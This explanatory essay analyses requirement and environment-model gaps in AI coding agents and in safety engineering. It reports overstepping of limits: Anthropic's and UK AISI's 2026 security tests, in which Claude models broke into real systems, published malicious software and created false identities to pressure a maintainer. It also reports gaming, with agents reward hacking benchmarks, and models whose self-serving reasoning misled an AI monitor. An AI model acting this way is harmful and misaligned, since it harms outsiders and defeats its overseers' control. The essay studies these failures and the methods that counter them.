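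In a hallucination, the agent acts on a requirement or assumption it made up. It might delete entries older than thirty days when nobody asked for that, or call a compression library that does not exist. The written R and M stay the same, but the agent works from its own versions, which are further from what people want or what the world is like. Reward hacking, by contrast, exploits a gap that already exists. Krentsel and colleagues find both hallucination and reward hacking in one of the 2026 security-test incidents.

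The imaginary library is a misread environment in which the false assumption comes from the system itself. A test that runs the code should catch it immediately, unless an attacker has published a package under the invented name. Krentsel and colleagues say attackers do this. The deleted entries could be harder to catch because few tests run for thirty days.

Krentsel and colleagues' definition of reward hacking seems to exclude a case that most people would call reward hacking. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the AI was free to rewrite a whole file and deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. Cheng and colleagues call this reward hacking. But the program broke a stated limit and the evaluator accepted it, which looks like an evaluation gap, and Krentsel and colleagues don't count those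 as reward hacking. They could reply that M also includes assumptions about the evaluator, such as that a program cannot disable the evaluator's checks. But then one could call almost any faulty test a model gap.

### What search adds

An unusual combination of wind, speed and bank angle exposed the false assumption that the A320's designers had built into its braking logic. Nobody had selected that landing for its effect on the logic, whereas a coding agent tries many programs and keeps those that score well.

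Suppose that one in 1,000 of the programs an agent might write exploits a gap. Someone who writes a single program has a 0.1% chance of exploiting it. If the agent tries 1,000 versions independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and if that version has the highest score, the agent will keep it. The numbers are invented, and real versions are not independent. Each builds on feedback about earlier ones, which can lead the search to a gap sooner.

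Two studies suggest that exploits are common. Shetty and Jain (2025) asked AI models to make real software run faster and found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models new problems in an environment designed to prevent answer leaks. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

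*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes the counts more reliable, but they cover only loopholes that the researchers already knew about. They would miss a loophole like the predictable values that Jitskit found, which nobody at Berkeley had planted.

Programs that exploit a regularity in the test data are sometimes acceptable. On data from Meta, Jitskit used each key directly as a position in an array, without hashing it first. This raised throughput by 17%, but it worked only because the test keys were closely packed whole numbers. With other keys, the store could silently return wrong data. Liu and colleagues treated this as a hack and scrambled the keys. They add that if real keys will also be closely packed whole numbers, the right response is to state this on the workload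 card, which makes the same code a legitimate optimisation. In terms of the satisfaction argument, the code is acceptable if the domain assumption it relies on is true.

### Reward hacking as a misspecified objective

Alignment researchers may find much of this familiar, since they have long treated reward hacking as the result of a misspecified objective, and so as a failure of outer alignment. Krentsel and colleagues cite that literature and use the dirt-dumping robot as an example too.

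The load-balancing program fits this description completely. People wanted the processors to share all the work evenly, and the objective rewarded evenness alone.

The key-value store is a less clear case of a misspecified objective. The stated objective was to complete as many operations as possible while returning the last value written. There was little wrong with that objective; the mistake was in the test data. The objective still counts as misspecified if it is defined as whatever the benchmark rewards, data included. This definition is consistent, but it covers both wrong goals and false assumptions about the world, so a team can't use it to decide which to correct. It also leaves out hallucinations such as the imaginary library, which no objective rewarded.

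Alignment researchers also ask what the agent is trying to do, a question that the framework of gaps tends to neglect. Krentsel and colleagues stress that reward hacking requires no intent to deceive, and that agents often lack the background knowledge of experienced developers. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, give a reason to expect this lack of knowledge. Needs that people never speak or write down are unlikely to appear in a language model's training data. That could explain why an agent misses one company's unwritten refund policy. It is a poor explanation for the key-value store, because programming textbooks state that a database keeps the data people put in it.

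Spelling out a requirement does not always work either. *The benchmarkpocalypse*, an essay on the programmer Dan Luu's website, discusses an AI-written text-search program that seemed to be 40% faster than the fastest general-purpose rival. It was four times slower on the hidden benchmarks that seemed to matter. The essay concludes that agents can win benchmarks in meaningless ways even when people tell them not to. Telling the agent that hidden tests existed helped more than instructions alone.

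If an agent ignores a clear instruction wherever the tests do not check for it, better requirements will not be enough, because the problem lies partly in what training has taught the agent to pursue. Much of the reward hacking in these cases is therefore an alignment failure, in which either the objective was wrong or the agent disregarded the right one. Misalignment is a weaker explanation for hallucination and for the predictable test values, where the problem was a false assumption about the environment.

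### Whether anyone can certify that a gap is closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, somebody would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept. Asking them about every possible case does not work. They can often judge an example more easily than state the rule behind it, they change their minds as they see what the system does, and listing every case would require a complete description of the world, which is the problem of the model gap again. Training software to predict their judgements does not solve this, because the software could match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case.

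For the model gap, no reasoning inside M can show that M leaves nothing out. Adding detail produces a larger M, which may also leave something out. Developers could test the program in the real world, but some conditions, such as a large power failure, are too dangerous or expensive to create, and others do not exist yet.

This part of the argument is hard to fault, and it agrees with Jackson's observation that general statements about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. The part about requirements sets a higher standard than safety needs, because R can prevent harm by permitting only acceptable things, even if it also forbids some things people would have liked. If an agent may only suggest refunds, not pay them, people have much less behaviour to judge, but they would still have to judge the rest in conditions that nobody can list completely.

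The argument also doesn't show how large a gap is. Even if nobody can certify that a gap is closed, it may be trivial or may not exist. Engineers can't certify that they know every condition a bridge will face either, but they can still have good reasons to let people drive over it.

Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for bounded problems. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, *x* and *y*, and must output

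(*x* + *y*) mod 256

so that 200 plus 100 gives 44. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one can check them all. If people want nothing else from the circuit, and it follows fixed rules of logic, both gaps are closed. But this covers only the arithmetic. Once somebody cares about how fast the circuit is or whether it works in the heat, R and M have to grow, and either may leave something out.

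### Revising the requirements and the tests

Since R, M and E stay fixed while the agent works, Krentsel and colleagues propose an outer loop in which people revise them. When evidence from testing or use casts doubt on a program, a team would:

1. Save what it needs to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Decide whether the fault lies in P, R, M, E or a safeguard around the program.
3. Correct whatever was at fault.
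4. Run the agent again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with a tested way to withdraw it.

For the key-value store, the team would add the requirement about arbitrary values, make the benchmark's values unpredictable, and perhaps monitor whether clients get back what they wrote. AI could do much of this work, but accountable people would make the decisions with serious consequences. The team would treat the agent's code as possibly compromised until independent evidence showed otherwise.

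They also argue that adding more AI reviewers is not enough, because reviewers who work from the same R, M and E can miss the same faults. Jitskit's results partly support this. Ten rounds of code auditing missed a fault that corrupted 3 of 675 million reads, and a large correctness test exposed it. But Jitskit's auditor, another AI agent, caught the trick with Meta's keys even though it worked from the same cards as the other agents.

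Krentsel and colleagues argue for the outer loop from cases like these and from established engineering practice, but they do not test it. Other researchers have tried parts of it. Bejda and Ahmed (2026) had an agent rebuild a benchmark until its pattern of processor use was at least 98% similar to the live system's. This revises M using evidence from the live system, though a benchmark could match the processor use closely and still contain predictable values.

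Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, come closest to testing a loop that revises E. They took 30 programs that AI had developed from human-written originals, searched for inputs on which the new version did worse, and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases, the new program became much slower on some workloads, and others crashed or used too much memory. One program assigned copies of experts in batches of 20 and crashed when there were only eight experts to choose from.

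Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent such weaknesses in one of the AI systems. Warning it about them in its instructions did not work. Next, they ran their checker on every candidate program, penalised any that failed and returned the failing input to the AI. The final programs had no weaknesses that the checker could find, but some of the gains had nearly vanished:

| Task | Improvement over the human-written program, original evaluator | With the checker added |
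|---|---|---|
| Assigning AI models to processors | 19% | 0% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 49% | 3.9% |

The checker did not lower scores on every task. In load balancing, the program developed with the checker scored 0.153, compared with 0.141 for the one developed without it and 0.126 for the human-written original.

The experiment shows that revising the evaluator can work better than a warning. It covers only part of the outer loop, because an automated search found the weaknesses, rather than people using the programs, and no person had to decide what the requirements should be. The checker needs an older program for comparison, which a team building something new does not have. The AI also developed its final programs using feedback from the same checker that then passed them, so they may still have weaknesses that the checker cannot detect.

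## Claude's 2026 security tests: a false description of the environment

Jitskit's agents relied on people's descriptions of their task and surroundings. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested the hacking skills of its Claude models, which were wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, and some of them broke into the systems of real organisations.

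Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the faulty set-up. Six weeks later, after experimenting on the recorded episodes, it concluded that the false description did not fully explain the models' behavior.

### The open connection

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. A partner company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed at the time. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the underlying models could do.

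Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes all four.

| Model | What led it to real systems | What it did there | How the episode ended |
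|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took over an outside organisation's machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real one | Downloaded and altered users' records | The company's system stopped responding |
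| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant malicious software where the fictional company would install it | Published the software in a public repository, and used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

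In the satisfaction argument for such a test, the requirement, R, is that nobody outside the exercise comes to harm, and the domain assumption, D, is that the test machines cannot reach the internet. If D is true, R holds almost whatever the model does, so the specification can leave the model free to attack anything it finds. Anthropic's prompts did this by setting no limits on where to look for the flag. But D was false, so only the model's own conduct protected outsiders.

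The false assumption seems to have come from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although Anthropic's account does not specify what each company thought the other had arranged. Anthropic then included the assumption in its prompts to the models.

### Three diagnoses in six weeks

On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The models had been given a false description of their environment, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

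Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

The July diagnosis treats the models much like Christiano's apple-buying assistant, which is aligned but misinformed.

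By 31 August the diagnosis had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

The assessment of 9 September calls the two issues biased reasoning and recklessness. It also withdraws the July claim about what the models believed, because Anthropic had based that claim solely on what the models wrote. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment, so the operational failure remains part of the diagnosis.

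All three diagnoses are a company's judgements of its own products. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had published no findings by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from that document alone, so their review does not check the incident findings.

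### Testing whether the false belief caused the harm

If a false belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should stop the harm. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers took a recorded episode, stopped it at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. When they wanted it to continue for several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses.

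They measured both what the model wrote and what it did, which helps explain why an attack might continue after researchers add evidence that the internet is real. If the model still writes that everything is simulated, it may have missed the evidence. If it now writes that the target may be real but attacks anyway, the false belief was not the only thing keeping the attack going.

| Model | Change to the recorded episode | How often the model carried on |
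|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
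| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | 0% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because Anthropic measured something different for each. For Mythos 5, it counted actions outside the test environment, and in the last condition it counted attempts to publish the malicious software. For Opus 4.7, it counted any contact with the real company's system. For the internal model, it counted continuations in which the model did not back off within ten actions.

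The Mythos 5 figures in the table come from the point just before the model committed to its plan. When the researchers showed it technical signs that the target was real, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. At a slightly earlier point, when it was still exploring, it also carried on at about the same rate whatever the researchers showed it.

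The plain statement stopped the model from publishing the software by the original route, so its beliefs about the environment did have some effect on its behavior. In 22% of continuations, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results are consistent with a model that continues unless it is certain that its target is real, which is a dangerous rule. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. If its estimates are accurate, a model that attacks when the chance is 5% will hit a real victim about once in every twenty attempts.

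When researchers asked why it was going ahead at 5%, Mythos 5 lowered the figure to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. In 56% of the cases where it admitted some possibility of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated to saying that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of those cases.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's system. It therefore learned nothing new from evidence that the business was real, but it usually stopped the attack when it saw signs that it lacked permission. Of the three models, it comes closest to Christiano's assistant. Still, an assistant that meant well might have checked, and Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time in the re-runs. When researchers asked who had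 given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none.

The internal research model had been the reassuring case in July, because it recognised a real company and stopped without anyone telling it to. When Anthropic re-ran the episode from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It might still have stopped later. If every further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, then after 120 actions the chance of having stopped would be

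1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%

But if a model that continues once tends to continue again, many of these runs might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which description is more accurate. Either way, one fortunate run was poor evidence for the July suggestion that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

Resampling starts the model from a transcript that already contains many steps towards the attack, so some of its misbehaviour may come from continuing that transcript. The edits and simulated responses may also look slightly wrong to the model. These problems affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons, since every condition for a given model starts from a similar transcript. The Mythos 5 result depends on a comparison, so it is more persuasive than a single rate would be.

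### A picture of the world that suited the task

Anthropic also studied how Mythos 5 arrived at its view that the internet was simulated. Researchers showed each response the model had received from outside systems, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

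This comparison probably overstates the bias. Anthropic had told the model in the incident that it had no internet access, and a model that trusts that statement has a reason to read an ambiguous response as simulated. The copies judged each response without that context.

The change over time is harder to excuse. When researchers paused the episode and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to its plan. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software, although signs that the internet was real had kept arriving. (It rose again after the harness condensed the transcript for the second time.)

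Such answers are an imperfect guide to what a model believes. They varied with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers called the question a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation included some sign that the surroundings were real. These translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive.

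Whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or insincere, its assumption about the environment did not come from the prompt alone. It interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and its drive to finish the task seems to have helped sustain the assumption. The A320 at Warsaw was different, because the sensor on its left landing gear leg registered an uncompressed leg regardless of what the pilots were trying to do.

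Training may explain part of this, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and a model that assumed it was in one would usually have been right. The robot that learned to patrol the walls made a similar mistake when it relied on something that was true only in its training rooms. But Mythos 5 also had to treat the assumption as permission to do harm. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it had justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was simulated.

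Anthropic also now regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without a set of impossible tasks, in which the model earned reward only by accepting failure. The company had trained another version with these tasks, but its employees found the released one more usable. Later it compared the released model with a version trained on a larger set of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but thinks that leaving out the tasks probably contributed, a problem that a more accurate prompt would not have fixed.

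The model's account of its surroundings could also mislead a safeguard, an AI monitor that reviews episodes after the fact. When Anthropic gave the monitor the Mythos 5 transcript with the model's reasoning included, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed only the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

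### Newer models in a rebuilt test

Resampling shows how a model continues an episode that is already under way. To find out how often models would start one, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
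|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5, but still caused severe harm in almost a third of runs, and only after writing that their surroundings were fake. This time they were right, so these runs don't show how they would treat real targets. The AI that played the outside world was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. Anthropic does not know how often such impossible tasks occur in ordinary use.

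Other exercises suggest that the problem also occurs outside hacking. Anthropic set coding and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### The UK institute's test, where access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave its models internet access so that they could download tools. Nobody had told the models that they were offline. AISI did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

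AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

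Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the model to think the exercise had no permitted solution. But the model also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the behaviour required neither a false statement about internet access nor an apparently impossible task. Mythos 5 also made a false assumption of its own, referring to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

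In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of replaying the episode in simulation. The harness periodically condenses a long task into a summary. The researchers stopped the episode just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real.

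After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

These results are worse than Anthropic's, where one plain statement was enough to keep Mythos 5 from publishing its software. Some of the difference may be because Anthropic put its statement in the latest response the model had received, while AISI's additions were part of a long summary.

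Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 found a file in the project with instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would presumably have gone in both directions.

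Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all of them Anthropic's. Opus 5.5, the one model that did not attack, wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment, so its restraint may not carry over to ordinary work.

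### Two ways to classify the Anthropic incidents

Krentsel and colleagues use their framework of gaps to classify Anthropic's first three incidents. They find a requirement gap, because the written requirements didn't oblige a model to stop or ask for help when the environment contradicted its description. They also find a model gap, because the environment model described the test environment as isolated when it was not. In their terms, the models were reward hacking, because they used the unintended access to pursue the flag, and also hallucinating, because they kept acting as if real systems were simulated.

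Two of the incidents provide good evidence for the requirement gap. Anthropic re-ran the internal research model's episode with an added instruction that let it end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every run, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the harness did not let it. For these two models, a working way to end the task might well have prevented the harm.

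Reward hacking is a less convincing label. Krentsel and colleagues define it as when the evaluator accepts a bad result, but the Mythos 5 run ended without the flag. Hallucination fits Mythos 5 and the internal model better than Opus 4.7, which usually said that its target was real. If Opus 4.7 invented anything, it invented permission, which is part of the requirements, not the environment model.

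Krentsel and colleagues rely on Anthropic's July report and quote its judgement that the failure was mostly operational. Their framework explains well why a model with a false picture of its environment does harm. It has no separate category for a model that acknowledges its target may be real and attacks anyway, which Anthropic later found in the Mythos 5 re-runs. Anthropic's incidents suggest adding a requirement that the model stop whenever the target might be real. But Mythos 5 had already written that attacking a real target would be wrong, so the lack of that requirement mattered less than the model's readiness to set aside a rule it could state, which is a failure of alignment.

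### Instructions in place of descriptions

In August Anthropic advised its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". Jackson and Zave draw the same distinction between optative statements, which express what people want, and indicative statements, which describe what is the case.

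An indicative statement, such as that a model has no internet access, can be false. A model that then finds a working connection can conclude either that the prompt was wrong or that what it has reached is not really the internet. Mythos 5 and the internal research model drew the second conclusion. Jackson had noticed that human readers also interpret undefined terms in ways that keep a statement true. An instruction not to use the internet avoids this problem, because a working connection does not contradict it.

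Instructions also specify what to do when something goes wrong. "You do not have internet access" gives a model no guidance on how to behave if it does have access, and the designers had not expected the question to arise.

An instruction works only if the model obeys it. Anthropic came close to testing this when it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the decision, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These runs lasted for hours and included more than a thousand actions, so an instruction given at the start could be many turns back by the time it mattered.

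A model can also reinterpret an instruction. In another of Anthropic's simulated tests, a model argued that publishing software to a registry did not count as attacking it. A model that mistakes the real internet for a replica could likewise decide that a ban on "the internet" does not apply. A list of the systems it may touch is harder to reinterpret, and Anthropic advises specifying the permitted targets and actions as well as the network boundaries.

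In the satisfaction argument, changing the wording replaces the assumption that the environment is sealed with the assumption that the model will follow instructions. Neither assumption is safe to rely on alone, so Anthropic also asks its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each exercise has a permitted solution, and watch each run live so that a monitor can end it if it goes out of scope.

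## Methods for finding missing requirements and false assumptions

The checks that Anthropic now asks its partners to make guard against assumptions that have already failed. Requirements and assumptions that nobody has considered are harder to find. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a delivery robot that blocked a woman in a wheelchair by standing still. Hollander, who co-founded Foretellix, a company that helps others test driverless vehicles, thinks probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing.

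### The robot on the kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue. A Starship Technologies robot was waiting on the kerb ramp opposite, the short slope from the road to the pavement. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ, a centre on disability and journalism, Ackerman describes sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green. She squeezed past the robot over the sloping edge of the kerb.

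Starship's explanation complicates Hollander's. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), the company said it meant its robots to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that crossing. Starship had therefore considered where a waiting robot should stand, although it did not say whether wheelchairs were the reason. On this account, the failure was at least partly a misreading of the environment.

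After watching the robot's video, Starship issued a second statement that omitted the first one's apology and said Ackerman had passed the robot without stopping. Ackerman replied that the robot had still been in the way, The Pitt News reported in *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*. Before testing resumed, Starship changed its maps to leave more room at crossings, according to CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*.

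Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user, met a robot in the middle of a pavement the same day and could not get round it. Better maps of crossings would not have helped her. A requirement that robots never block the only route someone can use would have covered both cases.

### From losses to causes

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a method for finding hazards, ideally before anyone builds the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, which we can apply to the robot.

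**Losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury, an undelivered meal or somebody being unable to use the pavement. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. For example, a robot occupying a kerb ramp is a hazard because it could leave someone in the road when the lights change, even though it does no harm while nobody needs the ramp. Analysts turn the hazard into a constraint that robots must keep kerb ramps clear. They can also add what has to happen if the constraint is broken, such as the robot moving off when someone approaches.

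Analysts could easily miss Ackerman's case at this point. Leveson and Thomas write that management, regulators or customers may define the losses, and Ackerman was none of these. Tomko could not have been a customer, because the robots were too low for her to reach. The handbook allows losses to any stakeholder, but this covers passers-by only if someone counts them as stakeholders. Starship said it had tested its robots with disability organisations and named three, but two of them work mainly with blind and partially sighted people, many of whom can step off a kerb where there is no ramp.

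**The control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In a simple version for the robot, Starship's staff supply maps to the navigation software, the software commands the motors, and cameras and other sensors report back. The diagram sometimes makes gaps obvious. Ackerman, for example, reported on Twitter that the robot was in the way. If the diagram has no arrow from the people around the robot to the company, they have no direct way to report such a problem.

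**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| The command to drive is... | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The robot stays on a ramp that a wheelchair user needs to get off the road |
| Given | The robot drives onto the ramp as somebody is coming up it |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The robot leaves the ramp only after the traffic lights have changed |
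| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot starts to leave but stops halfway across the ramp |

Analysts using STPA would consider Hollander's example in the "not given" row, where they have to ask when staying still could be dangerous. They would probably think first of a robot that stops in the middle of the road. To think of the ramp, they would need some knowledge of how wheelchair users cross a street, and the row is much easier to fill in after the incident than before it.

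Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible, since a system either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it does give can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst can still miss entries within a category, because there may be any number of situations in which staying still is unsafe.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. Many of these involve the controller's process model, its picture of the thing it controls and of the surroundings. The robot might stay on the ramp for several reasons:

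- Its map is wrong, so the software places it behind the ramp.
- Its map is right, but the software has no rule about keeping ramps clear.
- The software detects a person nearby and obeys a rule against moving close to people.
- The software commands the robot to move, but a wheel is stuck.

Starship's account is consistent with the map having been wrong. The rule against moving close to people is a harder problem, because it is usually a good rule and correcting the map would not change it.

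Human controllers can also have false beliefs about what they control. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the pilots assumed that its thrust reversers had deployed as usual and quickly applied high engine power. The reversers had not deployed, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards. Leveson and Thomas also include controllers that receive correct information but misinterpret or ignore it, as Mythos 5 did when it explained away signs that the internet was real.

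The handbook's main worked example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. The handbook lists reasons the brakes might not come on after touchdown, including aquaplaning and conflicting signals during a crosswind landing, which is close to what happened at Warsaw. Leveson and Thomas were writing 25 years after that accident, so their example shows how analysts can organise what they know about landings, but not that they would have predicted the accident.

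STPA also differs from Boeing's analysis of MCAS in how it treats safeguards. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a backup system or an alert pilot would probably prevent the harm. Analysts following this rule would have listed "MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight" and written a constraint against it, however quickly Boeing expected pilots to react. Boeing knew that MCAS could activate by mistake, but its error was to underestimate the consequences. STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate how often each scenario will occur.

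### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on Leveson's theory of accidents, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Older methods mostly look for failures, such as a burst pipe or a dead sensor, and the chains of events that follow. Leveson argues that accidents can also arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified.

In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When ferries in Washington state carried the cars with their engines off, the devices disabled them. Drivers could not get the cars off the ferries, and the whole service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had worked as designed, but their designers had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen, which is usually true on a street but not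 on a ferry.

In another example, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as planned for a test. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew about this rule, which made sense in combat but was dangerous in a test.

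Reliability and safety are different properties. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) defines reliability as the probability that something performs its required function under specified conditions for a given time. If the required function is dangerous, or the conditions change, greater reliability does not make the system safer. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in which a computer opens two valves, one for a catalyst and one for cooling water. The reactor is safe only if water is flowing whenever the computer adds catalyst, so the computer must open the water valve first. If the requirements omit this order, a computer that follows them perfectly may still open the catalyst valve first.

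*System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability* (Atherton, 2005) describes an aircraft engine controlled by two independent computers that powered up at different times during a start. They ordered maximum fuel flow, which caused a brief fireball at the back of the engine, and the pilots' shutdown command failed to close the fuel valve. The software had passed extensive verification and validation, including ground tests. Its makers found about seven errors in the requirements for that part of the design. Only two were new in that version, and the rest had gone mostly unnoticed in earlier versions because other factors masked them.

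Atherton worked for an engine company and wrote the thesis under Leveson's supervision. Atherton also found that the company's engineers kept their assumptions separate from their specifications, as Boeing did with its coordination sheets.

Leveson argues that preventing part failures is not enough to make a system safe, though such failures still matter. The 737 MAX crashes began with one, and STAMP includes them among the causes of accidents.

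### How STPA compares with older methods

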